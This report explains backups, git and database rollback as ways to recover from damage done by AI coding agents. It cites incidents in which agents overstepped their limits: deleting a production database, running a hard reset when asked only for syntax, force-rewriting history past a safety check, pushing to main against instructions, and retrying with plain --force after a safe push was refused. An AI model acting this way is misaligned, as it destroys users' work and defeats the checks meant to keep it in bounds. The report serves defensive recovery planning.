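# Backups, version control and rollback as recovery from damage by AI coding agents

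## What coding agents can damage and how software is normally restored

A coding agent is a language model that does software tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features, move data and set up servers, but the commands that do this work can also delete files, databases and whole systems. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent on the app-building platform Replit deleted a customer's production database (the live data that users depend on). The platform's rollback feature then restored the database.

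Anyone who gives an agent access to real systems has reason to care how much of such damage people can undo, and how fast. This also affects how much people can learn from software mishaps about the danger of agents in general, since software offers unusually many ways to undo changes.

### How an agent comes to run commands

A coding agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a program around it called the harness, which turns some of that text into actions. The harness executes commands, applies permissions, prompts the user for approval and often offers some form of undo.

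*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as it runs in Codex. The user types a request such as "fix the failing tests". The harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a closing message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured instruction, for instance to run a command in the shell (the text interface for operating a computer). The harness runs the command, adds its output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a user who reads only the closing message sees very little of what changed.

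The shell matters most here because an agent can use it to start almost any program on the machine. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of misused file access, likewise describes agents in the major products as running with the user's privileges. If the user's laptop holds a password for the company's database or a key to its cloud account, the agent's commands can often use those too. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls this "ambient authority", meaning credentials and permissions that are automatically available wherever the agent runs.

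People give agents broad access mostly because the alternatives are inconvenient. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe two ways an agent gets authority. Either the user delegates their own access, or the agent receives an identity with its own permissions. In both cases, someone sets the permissions before knowing what each task will need. Their example is an assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub through a common type of access token. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's files and their history) that the user can reach. A request to summarise the open issues of one repository needs only two read-only tools. A narrower token would work for that request but fail on the next one if it were, for example, to repair a broken build.

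The harness could instead ask the user for each extra permission, but Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of such prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does suggest that prompts stop few actions. Databases also come with permissive defaults. Kaya and colleagues gave their test agents the account that each database's quick-start instructions provide, and for most of the products that account was a superuser that could delete everything.

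### What there is to damage

A coding agent can most directly damage the working files on the user's machine, including source code, the settings stored with it and the user's other files. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unescaped tilde in the shell stands for that directory.

Code history is the record of earlier versions that a team keeps in a tool such as git. An agent with write access can rewrite that record. For example, it can use git's force push command to overwrite the history of a shared branch (a line of development).

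Databases hold a business's records of its customers and transactions. A single statement can delete one row or all of them. Cloud resources are the rented servers, disks and networks that databases and other software run on, and a short command to the provider can delete any of them. Deleting a disk also deletes the database on it, and perhaps that database's backups.

### The ordinary means of recovery

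Engineers had to recover from bad commands long before coding agents existed, and the tools they built for this differ widely in what they protect against.

Version control records changes to files over time so that people can return to earlier versions. In git, the dominant system, a developer saves a version by committing it. Each developer works in a clone, which contains the project's full history, so Git's *About Version Control* treats every clone as a full backup that can restore the server if it dies. According to Git's *Undoing Things*, developers can almost always recover committed work, but they probably can't recover work they lost before committing it.

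Many harnesses also offer finer-grained recovery through checkpoints, which are saved states of the agent's session or working files. Claude Code copies a file before editing it and can later restore the old contents. Anthropic says its checkpoints cover only file changes, not databases, deployments or other remote systems.

A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps so that it can restore the data after a loss. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes backup as periodic copying to a separate set of storage devices, some of which may be offline. A backup does not include changes made since it last ran. Engineers can recover those changes with point-in-time recovery, in which they restore a full copy and then replay the log of later changes up to a chosen moment, ideally just before the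 mistake.

A snapshot records a disk, file system or database as it stood at one moment. It stores only the differences from the original data, so frequent snapshots take up little space. But Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if the original becomes unavailable, the snapshots are often unusable too.

A replica is a second database that continuously repeats every change made to the first. It helps when a machine fails or a data centre burns down, but it is a poor defence against a wrong command because it repeats that command too. *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how Google protects its services, warns that a mistaken deletion will probably reach every replica before anyone can isolate it.

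A staging environment is a separate copy of a system where a team tests changes before they reach production. The British government, in *Working in pre-production environments*, tells its teams to make staging as similar to the live system as possible. This similarity applies to software and set-up, but the Cabinet Office's *Development and Operation Policies* advise against keeping production data in staging, so a team that follows this advice cannot restore lost customer records from there.

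Soft delete hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period. Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common waiting periods, and in its experience most data problems are noticed within 60 days. A cloud provider can also do this internally, keeping data for up to a few weeks after a customer's program has deleted it.

An agent with an administrator's credentials may well be able to delete both the database and its backups. A copy is independent if it cannot be deleted with the credentials used to delete the original. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly recommend that servers and clients be unable to change the settings that protect their own data.

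### One bad afternoon at a web shop

Suppose a small web shop keeps its code in git and its customers, orders and payments in one production database. The shop backs up the database to a separate account at 02:00 every night. It also has a staging copy with invented customers. Kaya and colleagues built a similar synthetic shop, with production and staging data, for their experiments. Now suppose an agent makes a mistake at 15:00.

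| The agent's action | What brings things back | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a source file | The last commit, or a checkpoint | Edits since that commit, if no checkpoint covers them |
| Force-pushes over the shared branch | A colleague's clone | Commits that no surviving clone holds |
| Deletes the orders table | The 02:00 backup | 13 hours of orders, unless a log of changes allows point-in-time recovery |
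| Deletes the cloud disk under the database | The 02:00 backup, or the provider's soft delete | With the backup alone, 13 hours of all data |
| Deletes the web server | Configuration files in git, from which a tool such as Terraform can build a new server (infrastructure as code) | Settings that someone changed by hand, and files that existed only on the server |
| Emails every customer a false cancellation | Nothing; the shop can only send a correction | The effect of the first email |

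A noon snapshot stored on the same disk as the database would cut the loss of orders from 13 hours to three if an agent deleted the table, but it would probably be worthless if the agent deleted the disk. Restoring the orders table is harder than the middle column suggests, because loading the whole backup over the live database would also erase the day's new customers and payments. Engineers can avoid this by loading the backup alongside the live database and copying back only the orders.

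A replica would not have saved the orders table, because it would have copied the deletion moments later. The staging database contains only made-up orders, so the real ones could not be restored from it. But if the agent had run its command in staging first, the mistake could have been caught before it affected the real data.

### Prevention and recovery

Prevention stops an action, while recovery repairs its effect. Anthropic makes this distinction in Claude Code, where permissions control what the agent may do without asking and checkpoints reverse edits it has already made. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026), a review of public evidence on 50 agent systems, lists eight mechanisms. Human approval, sandboxes (which confine commands to part of the machine) and checks before an action takes effect are preventive. Resuming from a checkpoint, retrying, rolling back and compensation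 are used afterwards. Compensation is a new action that offsets an effect already committed elsewhere, such as a refund after a charge. The eighth mechanism, a log of what the agent did, lets a person work out what to repair but does not repair anything itself.

Preventive measures will not stop all damage by coding agents, and how much is lost then depends on recovery. Many harnesses filter commands by their wording. Zhong and colleagues show that this is unreliable, because a rule against the deletion command `rm` does not stop a line of Python from deleting the same file. A sandbox still exposes the files that the agent needs for its work. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from other suppliers need their own safeguards.

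Other kinds of damage can only be prevented. After a password leaks, its owner can replace it but cannot make it secret again. Recovery also depends on prevention, because a backup survives only if something stops the agent from deleting it.

### Degrees of recovery

Full recovery means the data and the system return to their state just before the damage. Partial recovery means only some of what was lost comes back, and the rest, like the shop's 13 hours of orders, is still missing. Permanent loss means nothing comes back.

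Researchers classify recovery differently. Zhong and colleagues sort reported harm into four grades: easy to recover, recoverable with substantial effort, partly lost and totally lost. The first two grades are both full recoveries and differ only in the work involved. Hapuarachchi grades whether a particular mechanism rescued the agent's run, and codes the outcome as recovered, partial, failed or unclear. A "failed" outcome is not necessarily a permanent loss, because a user whose undo command fails may still have last night's backup. This difference matters when comparing the two sets of figures.

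A full recovery can also come too late to be much use. Google describes an email provider that, after a long outage, announced that its users' messages and contacts were gone, then found several days later that it could restore them. By then, furious users had set up accounts elsewhere. Organisations therefore decide in advance how much recent work they accept losing (the recovery point objective) and how long they accept being without the system (the recovery time objective).

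### Kinds of evidence

Documentation comes first because it establishes what each mechanism is designed to do. It is better evidence of a mechanism's limits than of how recovery goes in a real incident, when the backup may be empty or the only person who knows the procedure may be away.

The case reports that follow start with mass deletions by people and ordinary scripts, which show how recovery goes when no AI is involved, and then cover deletions by agents. A detailed case can show which copy survived and why, but not how common that outcome is.

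Counts of field reports are broader but have their own bias. Hapuarachchi found 128 public reports of a recovery mechanism in real use, and for 98 of them the only user-side evidence is GitHub issues. People file those when something breaks, so many successful recoveries are probably missing. In surveys of restores, organisations instead report whether their backups worked when they needed them.

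The last measurements in this report come from controlled experiments. Kaya and colleagues applied 22 scripted mistakes to four database products, with and without a backup prepared beforehand, and then attempted each product's own recovery procedure. This isolates the effect of the backup, which incident reports cannot do. However, the data were synthetic, and the agents in the second half of the study ran on much smaller models than those companies now connect to their production systems. The report then covers the undo systems that researchers have designed for agents, and the dispute over whether mishaps that people can reverse are a fair guide to how dangerous agents are.

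## How to measure partial recovery

The term "partial recovery" covers both a shop that gets its database back without the last ten minutes of orders and one that loses three weeks of them. This vagueness matters because partial recovery is common. Hapuarachchi coded 54 of the 128 field reports as partial, more than any other outcome. Engineers compare such cases by two lengths of time, the period of recent work missing after the restore and the period the system was out of use.

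### Targets and results

The standard definitions come from NIST's 2010 *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest that part of a system can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems and on the organisation's work becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time before an outage to which the organisation can recover its data, given its most recent backup. People usually state it as a duration, such as 24 hours. NIST also defines a maximum tolerable downtime for a business process, such as invoicing, rather than for the computers behind it. The RTO must normally be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff still need time to reprocess data once the system is back.

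These are targets, and an actual recovery can miss them badly. If a company has an RPO of 24 hours but its nightly backup job broke nine days ago, a deletion today will destroy nine days of work. NIST's wording is inconsistent on this point. The guide defines the RPO as the point to which data "can be recovered", while NIST's glossary entry *RPO* uses "must be recovered".

Commvault's *data views for recovery readiness* describes a backup report that lists each computer's "actual recovery point" and "actual recovery time" next to its objectives. However, the report uses the times of the backup jobs to decide whether a computer met its recovery point objective. A job can finish on time and still produce a file that nobody can load, so an organisation only learns the real figures by restoring something.

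### How much work is lost

The basic formula is a subtraction:

**data lost = time of damage − time of the last usable copy**

If the web shop backs up its database every night at 02:00 and an agent deletes it at 23:00, the shop loses 21 hours of work. It would lose almost 24 hours if the deletion happened at 01:59, but only half an hour if it happened at 02:30. If damage is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is half the interval between backups, which is 12 hours for nightly backups and 30 minutes for hourly ones.

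Coding agents probably don't cause damage at random times, since many run while their users are at work. If the shop's agent makes its mistakes evenly between 09:00 and 17:00, the 02:00 backup leaves losses of 7 to 15 hours, or 11 on average. Moving the backup to 08:00 would cut the average to 5 hours at no extra cost.

Hours of lost data also only roughly indicate how much work was lost. If the shop sells between 08:00 and 22:00, the 23:00 deletion destroys a full day's orders, while a deletion at 07:00 destroys five hours of data containing almost no orders. A percentage of the data would often be even more misleading. Google points out that a 2 GB file with 99.99% of its bytes intact can still contain 200 KB of corrupt data, enough to stop most databases from loading.

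The formula specifies a usable backup, which may be days older than the latest one. *Designing for disasters* (Keeton, Santos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the worst cases for several backup schemes. If a disk array fails while a backup is running, the failure may destroy the unfinished copy, so the loss can reach two backup intervals. Off-site copies can be much older. In one scheme, an organisation makes a full backup every week and a smaller one every day, but sends tapes off site only after the next full backup is complete. If a fire destroys the building at the worst moment, the organisation loses 360 hours (15 days) of work.

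An agent that deletes the daily copies has the same effect as the fire. Everything changed since the last independent copy is lost, however old that copy is.

### How long the system is down

Downtime is a sum:

**downtime = detecting + deciding + finding a copy + transferring + replaying + checking**

The recovery time objective (RTO) has to cover the whole response to an incident. According to AWS's *Detection*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, an RTO of one hour gives staff that hour to detect the incident, notify the right people, escalate it, assess how long recovery might take, declare a disaster and finish the recovery.

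Transfer time is the easiest part to calculate because it is the amount of data divided by the speed of the link. A 300 GB database contains 2.4 million megabits, so moving it at 60 megabits per second takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. Real transfers can be slower than this estimate. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), its copy between disks, which was limited to around that speed, took about 18 hours.

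For the shop's deletion at 23:00, the whole sum might look like this:

| Stage | Hours | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 8 | Nobody looks at the site until 07:00 |
| Deciding | 1 | Staff work out what is missing and agree to restore |
| Finding a copy | 1 | They locate the 02:00 backup and the password for the account that holds it |
| Transferring | 11 | 300 GB moves at 60 megabits per second |
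| Replaying | 0 | The shop keeps no log of later changes |
| Checking | 3 | Staff test the checkout and compare orders with payment records |
| Total | 24 | The shop reopens at 23:00 the next day |

A link ten times as fast would cut the total from 24 hours to 14. An alert at 23:05 would save almost as much time without any change to the backups, if someone were awake to answer it.

Improving one of the two measurements can worsen the other. If the shop had kept a log of changes, it could have recovered nearly all of the 21 hours of work, but replaying the log would have lengthened the outage. Small backups that record only recent changes also slow recovery. In Google's example, engineers with a three-year-old full backup and daily increments since then would have to restore a chain of more than 1,000 backups. When Keeton and colleagues had software search for the cheapest overall design,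 it generally chose full backups alone, because the slower recovery from smaller backups cost more than they saved on tape.

People also disagree about when an outage ends. SNIA's *Recovery Time Objective*, a dictionary entry from a storage industry association, measures recovery time until applications and data are back in a "correct operational state". The trade publication TechTarget separates the time until service returns from "work recovery time", in which staff validate data, test important functions, notify users and enter transactions recorded by hand during the outage. Two companies could therefore report quite different downtimes for the same incident.

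Whether lost data or downtime matters more depends on the business. For an online retailer, Keeton and colleagues used a cost of $500 per hour of lost data, because the retailer can replace the data from other sources, and $500,000 per hour of outage. Losing 21 hours of data and spending 24 hours offline would then cost the retailer $10,500 and $12 million respectively. For a consumer bank they used $50 million per hour of lost data and $50,000 per hour of outage, so the same incident would cost about $1.05 billion in lost data and $1.2 million in downtime. These rates are illustrative and two decades old, but they show why a single score for how recoverable an incident was would be hard to interpret.

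### Damage that people notice too late

Organisations delete old backups to save space, and sometimes because privacy rules require it. They can therefore recover only if someone notices the damage before the last clean copy is deleted.

Suppose the shop keeps each nightly copy for seven days. On a Monday at 15:00, an agent runs a script meant to tidy up customers' addresses, but it attaches some of them to the wrong customers. The last clean copy dates from 02:00 that day and expires at 02:00 the following Monday, so the staff have 6 days and 11 hours to notice. After that, the shop still has seven backups, but all of them contain the wrong addresses. The time a team has to notice damage is the retention period minus the age of the last clean copy when the damage happened. With nightly copies kept for a week, a team can count on only six days, because the last clean copy may already be almost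 a day old.

Backup retention limits rarely matter after an obvious deletion, because the site breaks, someone notices, and last night's copy is almost certainly clean. Silent corruption leaves the site running, so clean copies keep expiring while the damage goes unnoticed. Google's study of 19 of its own data recoveries found that the hardest cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released.

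Some recent work on AI systems suggests that long delays in noticing failures are not unusual. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examines 36 public AI incidents. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Infrastructure failures were typically noticed within minutes or hours, while the slowest category took months. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant agent system over eight weeks. They stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person looking at the output caught about 70% of them. Both collections include failures other than damaged data, and Wu deliberately counted only silent failures, so the figures can't be used to estimate the typical delay in noticing an agent's database mistakes. But after a 60-day delay, many backup schedules would already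 have deleted the last copy made before the damage.

Agents may not catch such errors themselves. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into the tools used by six language models. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so some of that 58.8% was probably not real detection. Prompting the models to check each result made no difference. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were well behind the best of late 2026, so current agents may do better.

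Agents can also cause this kind of damage through ordinary editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that the leading models of last spring corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over a long series of edits. The errors were severe but sparse, so they are easy to miss in a quick review.

Even when a clean copy survives, late detection makes it harder to use. If the shop discovers the wrong addresses on Saturday, staff can restore just those records from Monday's backup, but they must keep any addresses that customers have corrected since. Google warns that bad data also spreads as other records copy or refer to it, and that software changes since the backup may have made it unusable. Engineers may then need to restore different records to different points in time.

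One remedy is to detect damage sooner. Google checks Gmail's stored data daily so that its developers learn of inconsistencies within 24 hours. Experiments on recovery can easily miss the problem of late detection. In the drill that Kaya and colleagues ran on one database, for example, recovery began seconds after each mistake.

### What a perfect restore leaves behind

Suppose the shop could restore its database to the second before the agent's mistake, within a minute of noticing it. Data loss and downtime would both be close to zero, but the incident could still have done lasting harm.

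The formula for data lost counts work only up to the moment of damage, but a full restore also discards whatever people wrote afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved original erased the second writer's work in all eight trials with a later edit. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, kept that work and removed the agent's edit in the four trials where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

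Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, a later writer added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action by deleting the table deleted the row too. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that checked only for that match would have counted the recovery as perfect. They chose their cases to expose such failures, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does. They recommend measuring separately whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work survived.

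Restoring data also cannot take back information that has already left the system. Waghmare and Sufi treat an action as exactly restorable only if someone saved the full earlier state, whoever is undoing the action already has authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Leaked customer records and the shop's false cancellation email both fail the last condition.

A restore can leave a system's records inconsistent with records held elsewhere. After the shop restores its 02:00 copy, its card processor still has records of charges for orders that are no longer in the shop's database. Staff can use those records to rebuild some of the orders. But the shop may also give a new order a number that already appears in another customer's confirmation email. GitLab moved its database's counters forward by 100,000 after its 2017 restore to avoid this kind of duplication.

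Agents add the risk of repeating an action. An agent that resumes from an earlier saved state may have no record of a payment it made after that point, so it requests the payment again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, explains that the second request tends to differ slightly from the first, so it is treated as a new one. Its remedy is to record irreversible actions outside the state that the restore rewinds, so the agent can reuse the old result instead of acting again.

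Downtime measures how long customers went without a service, but not what they lost as a result. The hourly prices that Keeton and colleagues used also omit these losses, because they cover costs to the organisation that runs the system. If a bookkeeping service is down for the last day before a tax deadline, its customers may have to pay fines, and restoring the service from a backup will not reimburse them.

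## What git can and cannot bring back

Git protects committed work far better than uncommitted work because of how it stores data.

### Objects, pointers and the reflog

Git's manual describes the tool as a simple key-value store. Git saves each piece of content as an object and retrieves it by a key computed from that content. When a developer commits, git stores a snapshot of all the project's files, as *The Git Object Model* explains, whereas many other systems store only the differences between versions. The commit is itself an object that records the snapshot, the author, a message and the key of the previous commit, called its parent.

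Changing a commit would change its identifier, so git never edits one in place. Commands that appear to edit history, such as amending the last commit, write a new commit and leave the old one in the repository.

A branch is a name that points to one commit. To show the branch's history, git starts at that commit and follows the parents back. If someone moves the branch back by two commits, those two disappear from the history but remain in the store. A user who knows the later commit's identifier can make both reappear by creating a new branch at that commit.

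That identifier can be found in the reflog, a log of where each branch pointed before every move. Repositories don't share reflogs, as Wizard Zines' *the reflog* points out, so it exists only in the clone where the moves happened. If the reflog is gone too, `git fsck --full` lists every object that nothing points to. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates this by deleting a reflog on purpose and then finding the lost commit.

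Git eventually deletes such objects in a clean-up called garbage collection, but a reflog entry protects the commit it refers to. According to Git's configuration manual, entries expire by default after 90 days, or after 30 days if the commit is no longer part of the branch's history, as is the case for lost commits. Once the entry has expired, the next clean-up removes the commit if it is more than two weeks old. Automatic clean-up starts only when the repository has about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packed files, so a lost commit can last well beyond 30 days in a repository with little activity.

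### What each destructive command leaves behind

| Command | What it removes | What survives, and where | For how long by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` to an older commit | Later commits from the branch, and all uncommitted edits to files that git tracks | The commits, through the local reflog | At least 30 days |
| `git checkout -- file` or `git restore file` | Edits to that file since the user last added or committed it | The last added or committed version | As long as a commit in the history holds it |
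| `git clean -f` | Files that git does not track | Nothing in git | – |
| `git push --force` | Commits from the server's branch | The commits, in any clone that had them and for a while on the server | Indefinitely in a clone whose branch still includes them; on the server, until the host cleans up |
| Deleting the `.git` folder | Every local commit, branch and reflog | The working files, plus whatever another clone or the server holds | As long as that other copy exists |

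A hard reset also deletes untracked files that are in the way of tracked ones, according to Git's manual. Adam (2024) shows in *Git: avoid reset --hard, use reset --keep instead* that `git reset --keep` moves the branch in the same way but keeps uncommitted edits. If an edited file differs between the two commits, the command stops without changing anything.

Running `git add` gives an edit some protection even before a commit, because it stores the file's contents as an object. If an agent then discards the edit, the contents usually remain for at least two weeks, but without a file name, so the user must look through the objects that `git fsck` lists.

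By default, `git clean` deletes nothing without the `-f` option, but an agent can include it. According to Git's manual, adding `-x` makes the command also remove ignored files, which a project has told git to leave alone, typically because they hold passwords or can be rebuilt. Losing a settings file with the only copy of a shop's payment key is much more serious than losing a file that can be rebuilt.

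Git never stored those ignored files, untracked files, or edits that nobody had added or committed, so it cannot bring them back. It does not store the contents of a database either. If an agent runs a faulty script that empties the shop's orders table, the repository may still contain the code that creates the table, but git cannot restore the orders. Zhong and colleagues rated 31% of the file-misuse reports with a known outcome as easy to repair, for instance with `git checkout`.

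### Recovering three overwritten commits

Suppose the shop's shared branch, `main`, ends at commit B. A colleague adds commits C, D and E and pushes them to the server. Meanwhile an agent makes its own commit, X, on top of B. The server rejects the agent's push because it would drop the colleague's work, and the agent pushes again with `--force`.

```
Before   A--B--C--D--E     main on the server
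After    A--B--X           main on the server
             \
              C--D--E      still stored, but on no branch
```

The easiest repair starts from the colleague's clone, where `main` still points to E. She downloads X with `git fetch`, merges it into her `main` with `git merge origin/main`, and pushes normally. Evil Martians' *git push --force and how to deal with it* recommends asking a teammate with a recent copy to force-push it back. That is quicker, but here it would discard X.

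If she has already reset her clone to match the server, her own `main` points to X as well. Her reflog still lists E, so she can run `git branch rescue` followed by E's identifier. This brings back all three commits because E's history includes C and D. She can also recover them from the agent's clone, but only if the agent had fetched them before it overwrote them.

Suppose her laptop has been stolen and no other clone has the commits. The hosting service probably still stores them, and its activity log may show which commit `main` pointed to before the push. Someone can then create a branch at that commit through the service's website or ask its support staff to do it.

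Force pushes are among the more recoverable accidents because they can only overwrite commits that someone had pushed, so at least one other clone once held them. This is less reassuring if that clone belonged to another agent and sat on a temporary cloud machine. *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, by 孫昊, describes a collision in which one agent session overwrote four files and 30 minutes of another's work. The user recovered them in under five minutes.

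### The Jenkins accident of 2013

The same kind of recovery has worked on a much larger scale. Jenkins is a widely used tool for building and testing software, whose developers keep its plug-ins in separate repositories on GitHub. On 10 November 2013, one of its 680 developers started a code-review program with a misconfigured replication plug-in. Kawaguchi (2013) explains in *Summary Report* that the program pointed at a folder of 186 repositories, all cloned about two months earlier. The replication plug-in treated GitHub as a mirror of that folder and force-pushed the old copies over the current ones.

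Developers worked out the cause within several hours. Many then pushed their own up-to-date clones back, which restored most of the popular plug-ins within 24 hours. This didn't work for all 186, because some had several maintainers, none of whom could be sure of having the latest version. GitHub's staff therefore supplied a list of where the branches had pointed and restored most of them.

Kawaguchi checked that list with a program that read GitHub's public record of recent pushes. In the recovery thread, *Commits and refs affected by "git push -f"* (Kawaguchi, 2013), he reports that GitHub had restored only the `master` branches and missed nine other branches. Its list also wrongly showed two repositories as having lost nothing. Most of the remaining repairs moved a branch forward to its old commit, but in three repositories people had added new work since the accident, and Kawaguchi had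 to merge the two versions. He declared the recovery complete on 12 November, with every commit restored.

The commits were still on GitHub's servers, so the difficulty was finding out which commit each of the hundreds of pointers should refer to. A server's reflog would have shown this directly, but GitHub gave its users no access to one. Kawaguchi recommends that teams running their own git server turn on the reflog.

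### Agents that discarded work or rewrote history

Agents have caused worse losses with more ordinary commands. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a Cursor user describes asking only for the right syntax for a colleague's git problem. The agent supplied a `git fetch` command, then ran the hard reset and wiped out hours of work. Any work the user had committed would still have been in the reflog, but the uncommitted edits were gone. In another report, *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, the company replied that destructive git commands were a known issue and advised users to commit or stash their changes first.

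Git can bring back uncommitted edits that were stashed, because stashing saves them in git's own store. Razumovskiy reported in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* that all his uncommitted changes had vanished mid-session, and Cursor's staff replied that `git stash pop` should bring them back.

Committed work can also be lost. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a user had asked Claude Code to remove a file from a project's entire history. The agent made a backup branch, then ran `git filter-repo`, a tool for rewriting history, with `--force` to skip its safety check. The tool rewrote every branch, including the backup, and then ran garbage collection, which immediately deleted the old commits. Only 7 of about 32 commits remained, and the user had never pushed the project anywhere. Most of the work could be recovered from Claude Code's session log, which recorded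 the files the agent had read and written. Rebuilding the files from the log took a few hours, and the user spent three more days on a tool that could also rebuild the history. That tool only works for projects that Claude Code wrote from start to finish. A full copy outside the repository, which `git bundle` can create as a single file, would have made this recovery work unnecessary.

An agent's attempted repair can also make the damage worse. Karakun (2026) published a developer's account of a Claude Code session in which a faulty test pushed a broken settings file to the `main` branches of two repositories. To undo this, the agent used shallow clones that contained only the latest commit. Git reverts a commit by comparing it with its parent. Without the parent, the latest commit looked as if it had created every file, so reverting it deleted them all. The agent pushed the result without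 inspecting it, which removed 151 files from one branch and 723 from the other. It later restored both branches from full clones, since the deletions were new commits on top of an intact history. One of the pushes had also started a deployment of the live website, which stayed up only because the empty project failed to build.

In June 2026, Anthropic began blocking several of these commands in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier decides which commands may run. According to the release note, auto mode blocks hard resets, `git clean -fd` and similar commands unless the user asked to discard local work. Karakun's developer was using auto mode that summer, and it allowed every step because importing a module, reverting a commit and pushing are ordinary actions.

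### Branch protection

Branch protection is a set of rules on the server that can forbid force pushes to a branch or require review for every change. Unlike instructions to the agent, it applies regardless of which machine or script makes the push. Karakun's developer told an agent to use reviewed pull requests and then simulated an emergency. In 2 of 7 runs, the agent pushed its fix directly to `main` anyway. A local hook, a script that git runs before each push, kept `main` untouched in all 18 later runs. These were small tests by the hook's own author, and an agent could bypass the hook with a single option.

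Teams sometimes rely instead on `--force-with-lease`, a safer force push that goes ahead only if the server's branch hasn't changed since the clone last fetched it. Adam (2023), in *Git: Force push safely*, calls this protection weak because a clone can fetch new commits without anyone looking at them. Karakun's developer confirmed the problem in a test where the push discarded two commits. Adding `--force-if-includes` closes the gap by checking that the local branch has incorporated the server's latest commit. Neither option helps if the agent ignores the refusal, as the same developer's agent did in another session when its `--force-with-lease` push was rejected and it immediately retried with plain `--force`.

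Server rules also have gaps. An agent that pushes with its user's credentials has the user's exemptions from those rules, so a team needs to give it a separate account. Kawaguchi also warns that a ban on force pushes does not stop someone from deleting a branch or pushing an ordinary commit that deletes every file.

Branch protection can even hinder a repair. *When an Agent Deletes Itself* (Bob, 2026), a post published under the name of an autonomous agent, describes a commit that deleted 11,632 files from the agent's own repository. The agent's operator, Erik, reset the branch on the server, but the agent's clone still contained the bad commit, and the next automatic session pushed it back as a normal update. Erik had to switch off branch protection and reset the branch again. The clones that make a git repository easy to restore can also bring back the damage, so a repair has to include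 the agent's copy.

### Frequent automatic commits

Some users have their harness commit after every session or even every edit. Git can restore committed work, so a hard reset can then destroy at most the work done since the last commit.

Automatic commits can also record mistakes. *claude code ate my repo* describes ten agent sessions working in one repository and sharing one index, the file that lists what the next commit will contain. The index was damaged, probably when two sessions wrote to it at once, and git created a new one with a single file in it. An automatic commit then recorded about 875 other files as deleted. A model wrote the commit message, "chore: remove archived logs and obsolete project files", which would have looked routine to anyone skimming the history. The user noticed because the editor showed hundreds of untracked files, and restored everything from the previous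 commit. Giving each session its own git worktree, which has a separate working folder and index, avoids the collision.

Automatic commits do not help if they stay on one machine and an agent deletes the `.git` folder, so they need automatic pushes too. But if a pushed commit includes a password, every later clone contains it, even if the next commit deletes the file. Removing the password from the repository means rewriting the history, the same kind of operation that destroyed the unpushed project, and the rewrite does not remove the password from existing clones.

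## What database backups, snapshots and staging environments promise

Git does not store the rows of a database, so a shop that loses its orders table depends on the database software and its underlying storage to recover it. PostgreSQL and MySQL, two widely used open-source databases, handle the same mistaken command differently, including whether the user can still cancel it.

### Before and after the commit

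A transaction is a group of database statements that take effect together or not at all. The user opens a transaction, runs the statements, then either commits, which makes the changes permanent, or rolls back, which discards them. Both databases can roll back a deletion of rows this way, but they differ on `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and everything in it.

PostgreSQL can roll back a dropped table until the user commits. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL*, it can also roll back almost every other change to a database's structure, except adding or dropping a whole database or a tablespace (a storage location). MySQL commits a drop immediately, along with any earlier changes in the open transaction. It does the same when a user empties a table with `TRUNCATE TABLE` or alters its columns. If an agent using MySQL deletes 5,000 customers as a trial and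 then drops a table in the same transaction, it can't roll back either change. When Kaya and colleagues dropped a table and rolled back, the table returned on PostgreSQL and SQLite but not on MySQL or its close relative MariaDB.

This difference matters most for migrations, the scripts that change a database's structure. If a ten-step migration fails at step six, PostgreSQL can discard the first five steps, provided the script ran them all in one transaction. On MySQL, those five steps stay in place, and someone has to reverse them by hand or restore a backup.

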